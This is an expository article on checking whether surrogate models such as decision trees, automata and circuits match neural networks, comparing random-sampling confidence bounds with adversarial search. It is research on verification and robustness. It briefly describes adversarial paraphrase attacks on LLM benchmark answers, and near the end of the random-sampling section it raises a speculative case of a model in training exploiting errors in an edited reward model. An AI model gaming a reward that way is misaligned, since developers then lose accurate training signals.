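# Random sampling and adversarial search as evidence that a surrogate model matches a neural network

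## Surrogates, disagreement and two ways of looking for it

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people can read in place of a trained neural network. A network computes its output from thousands to billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can follow the computation by looking at them. A decision tree with fifteen yes-or-no questions is much easier to follow. If the tree gives the same answers as the network, anyone who understands the tree can predict the network's answers.

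Researchers check whether a surrogate matches a neural network in two main ways. They can run both models on randomly drawn inputs and count how often the outputs differ, or they can search for an input on which the outputs differ. These tests provide different kinds of evidence, and when either finds no disagreement, it is easy to conclude more than the test supports.

### Why people build surrogates

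*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published by Craven and Shavlik in 1995, presented Trepan, an algorithm that feeds inputs to a trained network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree to reproduce them. They wanted such a tree for two reasons that still hold. Designers and users need to know how a system reaches its decisions before they can rely on it, and a readable model may reveal patterns in the data that nobody had noticed. On four datasets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes matched the network's classification on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples, a share Craven and Shavlik called *fidelity*.

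Surrogates take many forms. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts finite automata from networks that read sequences. These automata are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols one at a time. A *circuit* keeps a small subset of the network's components and replaces the activity of the rest with fixed values or values taken from other inputs. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) builds scorecards for image classifiers, which add points when, for example, wheels or yellow panels cover enough of the picture. Researchers also replace whole layers of language models with sparse versions in which only a few units are active at a time.

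Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish *empirical* surrogates, which must agree with the network on a finite set of examples, from *faithful* ones, which must agree with it on every input in the domain of interest. Most surrogates in use are empirical.

The difference matters when someone uses the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network. Suppose a tree that stands in for a loan-approval network doesn't use the applicant's age. The two must match on all the relevant applicants for it to follow that the network ignores age too. Where they differ, the tree describes some other function, even if it is easy to read.

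*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on attributions, meaning which parts of the input drove the prediction. A surrogate can also match the network closely but predict real outcomes less accurately than a model trained directly on the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data.

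### Definitions

Here *f* denotes the original network and *g* the surrogate. The *domain* X is the set of all inputs on which *g* is supposed to match *f*. The *input distribution* D is the probability distribution over X from which random test inputs are drawn. A *disagreement* is an input x in X for which f(x) and g(x) differ or, if the outputs are numbers, differ by more than a stated tolerance.

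Two quantities summarise how badly the models disagree. The *disagreement rate* is a probability:

p = Pr(f and g disagree on x), with x drawn from D.

The *worst-case disagreement* is a maximum, and D does not appear in it:

max |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in X.

In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) study the maximum deviation between a model and a trusted reference model over every input the model might conceivably receive, including very improbable ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. They warn that a large deviation is only a reason to investigate, since two models may differ for good reasons. But a surrogate is meant only to match *f*, so any deviation beyond the tolerance is an error in its description of *f*.

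### Three questions with different answers

One can ask how often *f* and *g* disagree under D, how large the worst disagreement is, and whether they disagree on any input. These questions can have very different answers, as a toy case shows. Let X be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, let *f* return a number, and set the tolerance at 0.01.

| Surrogate | Inputs drawn from D | Disagreement rate p | Worst-case disagreement | Does a disagreement exist? |
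|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.005 everywhere | All, equally often | 0 | 0.005 | No |
| Off by 0.02 everywhere | All, equally often | 1 | 0.02 | Yes, 1,000 of them |
| Exact, except off by 50 at input 777 | All, equally often | 0.001 | 50 | Yes, one |
| Exact on even numbers, off by 50 on odd ones | Even numbers only | 0 | 50 | Yes, 500 of them |

The surrogate that is off by 0.02 has the highest possible disagreement rate but would be fine for most purposes. The one that fails only at 777 passes 99.9% of random checks, and whether that is good enough depends on what happens at 777. In the last row, random testing could go on forever without finding the disagreement. A positive p proves that a disagreement exists, but one can also exist when p = 0.

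Real surrogates show the same spread between the typical and the worst case. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested a published circuit for a task in which the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences of the form "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a necklace to ...". They compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Over a million test pairs, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace, a pattern that an average over all objects doesn't show. This suggests that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences.

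Measured disagreement also depends on which outputs are compared. For a second circuit, whose task is to complete a range of years, the maximum divergence was 5.31. Yet in the ten worst cases the circuit's most likely next token was the same as the model's, so comparing only top predictions would show no disagreement.

### A fidelity score belongs to a distribution

Since p is a probability under D, it can change when D changes, even if *f* and *g* stay the same. The same is true of every fidelity score, so "the surrogate is 99% faithful" is incomplete without a description of the inputs.

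Random sampling can understate disagreement partly because an average gives little weight to a small region. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple surrogates meant to explain a classifier's behaviour near particular inputs, then scored them on random points scattered around those inputs. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as large, close to the inputs. Only 4.3% of the random points fell that close, so the region of most interest had little effect on the score.

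The choice of test images had a larger effect on the scorecards of Tredowicz and colleagues. Across three main classes, the scorecards reached 99.0% fidelity on a measure that weights accepted and rejected images equally. But most of the rejected images were random photographs, which are easy to tell from a beagle or a school bus. When the rejected images came from the five classes nearest to the target in the network's final layer, fidelity fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles. The beagle score is low, since a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

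Surrogates fail in unpredictable directions on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified the models' internal representations. One simplified version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the original still worked almost perfectly but the simplified version deviated considerably, so someone relying on it would have underestimated the network. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested brackets, which would have led someone to overestimate the network.

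*Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how training shapes models, says that checking an explanation only on the distribution that produced it creates an illusion of understanding. It proposes testing on controlled distribution shifts. This helps, but each shifted test set is another distribution with its own p.

### Random sampling

In random sampling, a tester draws n inputs from D, runs *f* and *g* on each, and counts the disagreements. From the count, the tester can calculate an upper limit on p at a chosen *confidence level*. A 95% upper confidence limit is calculated by a rule whose result falls below p in at most 5% of repetitions of the whole test, whatever the true p is. If the n draws produce no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the rule is over many uses, not the probability that this particular surrogate is good.

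The rule also requires the draws to be *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the next. If a single draw misses every disagreement with probability 1 − p, then n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the confidence calculation depends on this formula. Tests can break the independence condition without anyone noticing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made a million test pairs by combining each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the activity outside the circuit. Because each sentence appeared in 1,000 pairs, they counted the million pairs as only 1,000 independent draws when they stated their confidence, though they noted that this understates the evidence.

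### Adversarial search

Adversarial search is any procedure that chooses inputs to make *f* and *g* differ, for instance by gradient ascent on their difference. When it succeeds, it returns a *witness*, a specific input on which the two models disagree. Anyone can confirm the disagreement by rerunning both models on that input, so no statistics are needed.

Weiss and colleagues compared the two approaches on networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses among letters. Their method proposes an automaton, looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to improve the automaton. When the network's internal states guided the search, the final automaton agreed with one network on 99.98% of its training strings. Agreement was only 87.12% when they used random strings instead, because random strings almost never contain deeply nested parentheses.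 Another network recognised simple email addresses and had made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings. The guided search still found a series of disagreements within seconds of each other, including "25.net", which the network accepted as an address. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found nothing beyond the example the researchers had supplied at the start.

A search that finds no disagreement is harder to interpret. In another of their experiments, the search found none between a network and an automaton with just two states, although the automaton turned out to be a poor match.

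### Weighing a clean result

Bayes' rule gives the general recipe for what a result should do to someone's confidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so a probability of 75% against 25% is odds of 3 to 1. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

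Suppose a surrogate either matches the network exactly or disagrees with it on 1% of inputs, and 100 independent random draws show no disagreement. This result is certain if the surrogate matches exactly, and has a probability of 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, if it disagrees on 1% of inputs. The likelihood ratio in favor of a match is therefore 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Someone who was 50% confident of a match before the test should now be about 73% confident, and someone who was 10% confident should now be about 23% confident.

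The calculation requires the probability of a clean result if the surrogate were wrong. For random draws, this probability follows from p, but for an adversarial search it depends on how good the search is at finding the kind of disagreement that exists, which the search's output doesn't include.

### A 20-bit example

One artificial case makes it possible to compare the methods on known ground. The inputs are strings of 40 bits, so X has 2^40 members, about 1.1 trillion. The models *f* and *g* each output one of two labels, and they give the same label on every string except those whose first 20 bits equal one fixed pattern. The tester does not know the pattern. The last 20 bits can be anything, which leaves 2^20 disagreements, or 1,048,576. If D draws all strings equally often, then

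p = 2^20 / 2^40 = 2^-20, about 9.5 × 10^-7.

There are more than a million disagreements, but a random tester will need about a million draws, on average, to find the first one. That number of draws depends on D. If half of the strings that occur in practice began with the pattern, p would be one half.

The example has two versions, which give every input the same label and therefore have the same p. In version A, the numerical output that determines the label shifts slightly with each of the first 20 bits that matches the pattern, although the label flips only when all 20 match. A tester who changes one bit at a time can tell from that output whether the change brought the string closer to the pattern. In version B, the output doesn't change until all 20 bits match, so a string with 19 matching bits produces the same output as a string with none.

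## What agreement on random samples proves

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D, and *f* and *g* agree on all of them. This can happen at any disagreement rate p below 1, but it becomes less likely as p grows. The tester can therefore rule out large values of p, with a stated risk of error.

### The zero-failure bound

All n draws agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let δ be the risk of error the tester will accept, for example 0.05, and find the value of p at which a clean sample has exactly that probability:

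(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This value is the *zero-failure bound*, an upper confidence limit on p at level 1 − δ. If the true p is larger than the bound, the probability of a clean sample was below δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln δ. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly ln(1/δ)/n. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the numerator is 2.996, which statisticians round to 3, and they call the resulting limit of 3/n the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the numerator is about 4.6.

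| Clean draws | Exact 95% limit on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the safe side.

The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 article whose title asks whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. Doctors needed a special rule because, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out, the usual approximate methods do not work when no adverse events occur. The width of the textbook confidence interval depends on the variation in the sample,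 which is zero when there are no events, so the interval would run from zero to zero.

Engineers use the same calculation for software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings call for it. The utility company wanted to show that the program failed on no more than 1 in 1,000 such demands. For 99% confidence, this takes 4,603 demands without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.01. Showing that a surrogate disagrees with the network on no more than 1 in 1,000 inputs, with the same confidence, takes the same number of random samples without a disagreement. The reactor program's target was modest because the reactor had other protections, including a simple backup system that used no software.

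### When some draws disagree

Most surrogates disagree with the network somewhere in a large sample. Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If k of the n draws disagree, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer disagreements would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound.

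For small rates, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n after one disagreement, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. The limit gets proportionally closer to the observed rate as the number of disagreements rises, and after 100 it is only about 18% higher. In the reactor example, Littlewood and Wright calculate that a single failure raises the number of demands needed from 4,603 to 6,636.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, leads to a limit that is easier to write down:

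p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit than the exact calculation when disagreements are rare. After 3,000 draws with no disagreements, Hoeffding's 95% limit is 2.2%, while the exact limit is 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% through Hoeffding would take about 1.5 million such draws instead of 2,995. The inequality is loose here because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a coin flip, and a count of rare events varies far less. This generality is useful for averages of something other than yes-or-no outcomes, such as the size of the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. For a count of disagreements, a computer can calculate the exact limit immediately.

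### Bounding the size of disagreements

To count disagreements between numerical outputs, a tester has to choose a tolerance. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso avoided this choice in their study of circuits by putting upper limits on percentiles of the divergence between circuit and model. The 95th percentile, for example, is the divergence that 95% of draws don't exceed.

Their method sorts the n divergences in the sample and picks one ranked a little above the percentile of interest. The binomial distribution gives the probability that the picked value is at least as large as the true percentile. With 1,282 independent draws, for example, the sample's 96th percentile is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 draws for the same guarantee. If the tester instead picks the largest divergence in the sample, 59 draws are enough. This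 is the zero-failure bound again, because the chance that all 59 draws fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power 59, just under 5%.

They applied the method to the circuits for giving objects and for year ranges, and to a third circuit, from a small four-layer transformer, that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. They chose the second input, which supplies the activity outside the circuit, in two ways. In free pairing it could be any sentence, while in matched pairing it had to share features with the first sentence, such as the place and the object.

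| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, matched pairing | Maximum, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Range of years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matched pairing makes the circuits look much better on average, but the worst cases improve less. For the object circuit, the mean falls by almost 90% and the maximum by 40%. The matched maximum is about 15 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who saw only the mean would have no reason to expect it.

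The million freely paired draws count as only 1,000 independent ones. In the Python results, for example, seven of the ten worst pairs came from a single draw of the second input. With 1,000 independent draws, the 95% upper limit on the share of pairs that exceed the observed maximum is about 0.3%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew the matched pairs independently, so all million count, and the limit is about 3 in a million. These limits cover how often a pair exceeds the observed maximum, but not by how much.

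The researchers drew sentences at random from templates and examined the worst ones. Although the study has "adversarial" in its title, it contains no adversarial search in the sense used here, because they did not optimise any input to increase the divergence. Doing so might reveal larger divergences within the same templates. The sentences about giving also mentioned only eight objects, and the researchers suspect that the circuit could do very badly on others.

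### Repeated checks during extraction

Programs that extract automata from networks test many surrogates, because they revise the automaton after each disagreement and test again. Weiss and colleagues used a directed search to find disagreements. A program can instead draw inputs at random and stop at the first automaton that shows no disagreement with the network. This method can provide a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, an accepted surrogate has a disagreement rate of at most ε.

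For a single test, n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws without a disagreement are enough, since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn). A series of tests needs more draws per test, because each test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. If every test carries a 5% risk, the chance that at least one of 20 bad automata passes can be as high as 64%.

The solution, which Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, credit to Dana Angluin, is to make each test stricter than the one before. The i-th test gets a risk of δ/2ⁱ. The risks δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ, however many tests the program runs. Putting δ/2ⁱ in place of δ in the formula for one test gives the sample size for the i-th:

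nᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 draws and the tenth takes 993. Each test takes about 69 more draws than the one before, a small increase that means the tester doesn't have to know in advance how many tests there will be.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this formula to extract automata that read nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, in the form of trees. Their program declares an automaton "equivalent" to its target when a sample of random trees contains no disagreement. For a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses, they set ε and δ to 0.05 because the network was slow to run, and at those settings the first test requires only 74 trees. "Equivalent" here means that, at 95% confidence, the automaton gives the wrong label to at most 5% of trees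 drawn in the same way.

Those labels did not always come from the network. One version of the program marked every unbalanced string as rejected without running the transformer, and produced an automaton that accepts exactly the balanced strings. When da Silva and Yovine ran the transformer on 78 of the unbalanced strings that had come up, it accepted 33 of them. The automaton therefore matched the labels but described the transformer poorly on unbalanced strings. A sample with no disagreements is evidence about *f* only if the tester has run *f* on the inputs.

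*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogates that are automata with a small memory for numbers, which lets them recognise patterns such as a rising series of prices. Each test draws 600 sequences and allows up to 30 disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, passing this part of the test means that, at 95% confidence, the automaton and the network disagree on at most 10% of sequences from the reference distribution. The Clopper–Pearson limit for 30 disagreements is about 6.7%, so the test supports a stronger conclusion than the paper states. The paper says that acceptance does not mean exact equivalence.

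In the second part of their test, a checker takes each sequence on which the two models agree and looks for a small change that would flip the automaton's label. If it finds none in 600 draws, the zero-failure bound implies, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.5% of sequences are ones on which the models agree but a small change would flip the automaton's label. The network's label may still flip near sequences where the automaton's does not. In the runs that reached a verdict, the checker also found 1,837 changed sequences that flipped an automaton's label but not the network's. Each is a disagreement close to a random sequence on which the two models agreed.

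Hong and colleagues test up to ten automata in a run, with fresh sequences each time, and point out that the risks add up over the rounds. Ten tests with a 5% risk each guarantee only 50% confidence in the agreement limit, and restoring 95% confidence would take 1,060 sequences per test instead of 600. The accepted automata agreed with the network on a median of 99.6% of the test sequences, well above the minimum.

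### Independence and the input distribution

All of these limits assume independent draws. Littlewood and Wright call this an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a reactor, where demands are usually far apart in time. It is less reasonable for a test set made of neighbouring video frames or sentences from the same few documents. Suppose 3,000 test inputs consist of 30 originals with 100 near-copies of each, and the models either agree on a whole family of copies or disagree on all of it. The sample then has only 30 independent draws, so finding no disagreements limits p to about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent draws would give.

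The samples must also come from a distribution that reflects the inputs expected in use. Chen and colleagues, who test ordinary programs, give the example of a branch that a program takes only when two 64-bit integers are both zero. Uniform sampling reaches that branch with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ per draw, so it will almost certainly miss any error there, even though both integers might be zero every day in practice.

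Changing the distribution of test inputs can make rare branches much easier to reach. A tool runs the program, picks a decision the program made and solves for an input that would reverse it. Restarting the tool after each batch of inputs makes the batches independent, so each batch can be treated as one draw. The resulting guarantee is that, with the chosen confidence, another run of the same tool with the same settings has a probability below ε of finding an error. This covers rare branches better than uniform sampling does, but it doesn't bound how often users will meet an error, because users don't choose their inputs with the tool.

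Bounding p requires inputs drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on earlier answers. On 15 artificial languages, da Silva and Yovine's learning algorithm tried 24,228 badly nested strings, and the targets rejected all of them. Applying the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 8,000 on the acceptance rate. Da Silva and Yovine explain that this would be a mistake, because the algorithm chose the strings in response to earlier answers and they are therefore not a random sample of anything. The targets do reject all badly nested strings, but only because they were built that way.

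### Repairing a surrogate after the test

The surrogate must be fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose a surrogate with p = 5% is tested on 1,000 inputs from a very large domain and disagrees with the network on about 50 of them. If we then add a list of those 50 inputs to the surrogate, each with the network's answer, it will agree with the network on all 1,000, and the rule of three will seem to limit p to 0.3%. But almost no future input will be on the list, so the true rate is still about 5%. The calculation fails because the surrogate was changed to fit the sample, which guaranteed agreement on it.

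A fresh sample solves this problem, as long as the tester also counts the attempts. Littlewood and Wright note that even an unrepaired program will eventually pass such a test if the tester repeats it often enough. A program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands passes the 4,603-demand test about once in 100 attempts. Angluin's formula and the correction described by Hong and colleagues both limit the total risk.

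A tester can reuse one sample for K candidate surrogates by listing them before drawing it and allowing each a risk of δ/K, which keeps the total risk at δ. Even with a million candidates, 16,812 clean draws are enough to limit p to 0.1% at 95% confidence, less than six times the number for a single candidate. This works for choosing from a list of small decision trees, but not for the patched surrogate above, because there are far too many possible sets of patches.

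Littlewood and Wright also object to restarting the same test after a repair, because an early failure is evidence that the developers work poorly and a new test of the same length ignores it. Their alternative assumes that, before testing, every failure rate is equally likely. Under this method, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the length of the next test from 4,602 demands to 5,635, while a failure at the very end of the first test lowers it to 2,033. But their calculation also assumes that a repair never introduces a new fault. This is risky for surrogates, because changing one branch of a decision tree can alter its answers on many other inputs. A tester who uses fresh draws and a smaller δ needs no assumption about what the repair did.

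### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

Even when every premise holds, a 95% limit does not make it 95% likely that p is below the limit. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 surrogates match the network exactly and the other 990 disagree with it on 0.11% of inputs. A tester runs 3,000 random inputs through each surrogate and declares p to be at most 0.1% if no disagreements appear. All 10 exact surrogates pass. Each of the others passes with probability 0.9989^3,000, or about 3.7%, so about 36 of them pass as well, and the declaration is false for about 36 of the 46 surrogates that pass.

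In 1,000 tests, the tester has falsely declared about 36 surrogates to meet the disagreement limit, which is within the promised 5% error rate. But those 36 are almost four in five of the 46 surrogates that passed. If most of the 1,000 surrogates had matched the network exactly, nearly all the declarations would have been true. The probability that a particular surrogate meets the limit therefore depends on how common good surrogates were before testing. This can't be determined from the sample, so calculating the probability requires a prior.

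### Rare disagreements and a billion uses

In the 20-bit example, *f* and *g* give different labels only when the first 20 bits of a string match a fixed pattern. A tester who draws 3,000 random strings has about a 0.3% chance of hitting the pattern. The tester will almost certainly find no disagreements and conclude at 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. This bound is correct, but it is about a thousand times higher than the true p of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Finding no disagreements has a probability of 99.7% if the pattern exists and 100% if it doesn't, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a disagreement exists. The tester would need about 3.1 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting the pattern. Versions A and B are equally hard for this tester, who compares only the labels.

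Whether a small p matters depends on how often people use the surrogate in place of the network. Over a billion inputs drawn from D, the 20-bit pattern would cause about 950 disagreements. A p of 0.001, which is about the 95% upper limit after 3,000 clean draws, would cause a million. The tester would need about three billion clean draws to lower that limit to one expected disagreement per billion uses.

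The limit is weak even for short periods of use. If p is 0.001, there is a 5% chance of at least one disagreement in the next 51 inputs. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a 99% limit of 0.001 as the failure rate, because the remaining 1% could correspond to any rate up to 1. The limit can also mislead by being too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire in later predictions and decisions. Suppose one surrogate has matched the network on 300 random inputs and another on 3,000. Someone who uses the limits as estimates will treat the first as ten times worse, although neither has shown any disagreement.

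All these predictions assume that future inputs come from D. If someone uses the surrogate to select inputs, the disagreement rate on those inputs can be very different from p. The earlier surrogate is exact on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 except for an error of 50 at input 777. Suppose that error is an overestimate and the network's outputs all lie between 0 and 10. Anyone who picks the input with the highest surrogate output will then always pick 777, so the disagreement rate is 100% on selected inputs, although it is only 0.1% on random ones.

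Even mild selection can have a large effect. If a program draws N candidates from D and keeps one, the chance that it keeps a disagreement can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one candidate is a disagreement. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 candidates, this is 63%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe a speculative case in which developers use a circuit to edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. The model being trained may then find outputs on which the edits fail. The mechanism is the same as with input 777, because training favours outputs with high scores, including scores that are high only because of an error.

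## What adversarial search does and why its failure has no error rate

Picking the input with the highest surrogate output led straight to the error at 777, which a random check has only a 0.1% chance of hitting. An adversarial search looks for such errors deliberately. It tries to find the input x in X with the largest value of

J(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|.

The maximum of J over X is the worst-case disagreement, and any input at which J exceeds the tolerance is a witness.

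If *f* and *g* output labels, a match doesn't show how close the models are to disagreeing. Searchers therefore usually maximise the gap between the numbers that determine the labels, such as the probabilities the two models assign to a class. They still compare the labels to decide whether an input is a witness.

The search objective has to include both the surrogate and the network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study sparse surrogates that replace parts of language models. People read a surrogate's active units, called features, as a description of what the model is computing. In one test sentence, about how someone could "culture a sample", four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concern biology. A search over small changes to the model's internal activity removed all four from the top eight. This doesn't establish that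 the surrogate failed, because the network's computation may have changed too. GPT-2, for example, changes its next-word prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym. To measure the mismatch, Ladner and Althoff run a separate search that maximises the difference between the network's internal values and the surrogate's version of them.

### Gradient ascent with restarts

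When inputs are lists of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and both models are differentiable, the standard method is *projected gradient ascent*:

1. Draw a random starting input from X.
2. Calculate the gradient of J at the current input. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which J rises as that number increases.
3. Take a small step in the direction of the gradient.
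4. If the step has left X, move to the nearest input inside X. For an image, this means raising any brightness below 0 to 0 and lowering any above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the input with the largest J.
6. Start again from a new random input.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η∇J(xₜ)),

where η sets the size of the step and Π is the move back into X.

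The restarts are necessary because the method only moves toward higher J. It ends at a local maximum, where J is higher than at all nearby inputs but may be far below its highest value in X. Starting from another point may lead to a higher maximum. The search on the word "culture" took 300 steps from each of eight random starts.

A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output is constant within each leaf (the set of inputs that take the same path through the tree). The searcher can instead stay within one leaf at a time and use the network's gradient to push *f* as far as possible above the leaf's value, then as far as possible below it. A tree with 15 internal nodes has 16 leaves, so this takes 32 searches, each with its own restarts.

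### Searching text and bit strings

Words and bits can't change by a small amount, so a discrete search changes whole words or bits and keeps the changes that increase J. The simplest version flips one bit or swaps one word for a synonym, runs both models, and undoes the change if the gap hasn't grown.

A more elaborate search learns which changes to propose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for paraphrases of test questions that make one language model answer wrongly while other models keep their original answers. It uses a separate model to write several paraphrases of each question, scores them on both criteria, and then trains that model on the best ones. The cycle can repeat.

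The 20-bit example shows how much a search depends on feedback. In version A, suppose *f* is the model whose output shifts with each matching bit, so every match widens the gap between the two models. The search starts from a random 40-bit string, where about ten of the first 20 bits already match the pattern. It flips the first bit, keeps the flip if the gap grows and undoes it otherwise, then does the same for the other 39 bits. After at most 41 evaluations, including the starting string, all of the first 20 bits match and the labels differ, whereas random sampling needs about a million draws to find such a string.

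In version B, the gap doesn't change until all 20 bits match, so the search undoes nearly every flip it makes. It tries the first 20 bits of its starting string and the 20 variants that differ from them in one place. These are 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, so the search has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Forty-one random strings would have had about twice that chance, because the search's last 20 flips change bits that don't affect the gap.

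### What a witness proves

A witness x* proves that *f* and *g* disagree on X, however the searcher found it. It also shows that the worst-case disagreement is at least J(x*). It gives very little information about the disagreement rate, which only has to be at least the probability of drawing x*. In the 20-bit example, the probability of drawing a single string is 2⁻⁴⁰.

The witness must belong to X. Ladner and Althoff search a continuous set of internal values that surrounds the values produced by real synonyms, and some points in that set may not correspond to any sentence. If X contains only sentences, a point found this way is worth investigating, but it isn't a witness until someone finds a sentence that produces it.

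Ladner and Althoff treat the largest gap they find as a lower limit, since a better search might find a larger one. Lower limits can still be informative. In GPT-2, the gaps they found grew in later layers, so the replacements have larger errors there, at least on the sets they searched.

### Why chosen changes succeed where random ones fail

An adversarial search can find disagreements very close to an input even when thousands of random changes to that input reveal none. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose *f* and *g* agree exactly on this image, and that increasing any one of the numbers raises or lowers *f* − *g* by 0.001 per unit, depending on the number. The tolerance for the difference between *f* and *g* is 0.01, and the tester changes every number by 0.01.

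The gradient gives the direction that raises f − g for all 3,072 numbers at once. If every change goes in that direction, the effects add up to 3,072 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.031, which is three times the tolerance. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √3,072 × 0.00001, or 0.00055. The chance that random directions reach the tolerance is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰.

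The chosen change is about √3,072, or 55, times as effective as a typical random one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives the same relationship for linear classifiers, which are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, work out how often random changes succeed. Take an input at distance ε from a flat boundary between two classes, and draw a random point from the ball of radius δ around it. In n dimensions, the point lands on the other side of the boundary with probability at most

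½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072 and random changes up to ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, this is about 1 in 10 million. The same formula applies to a surrogate if the boundary is the edge of a region where *f* and *g* disagree.

To test this on real networks, Sutton and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For the median pair, a gradient-based attack changed the classification of 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image. When the random changes were up to five times as large as the adversarial change, only 2.6% of these images changed classification under any of them.

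At ten times the length, random changes succeeded on 41% of the images. The flat-boundary formula predicts at most about 0.02%, so random changes must cross the boundaries of real networks more easily than the formula implies. This may be because the boundaries curve or because the attack didn't find the shortest route. Random changes did much worse on ImageNet, where each image is a list of 150,528 numbers. For one network, an attack succeeded on 94% of images, while random changes ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of those images.

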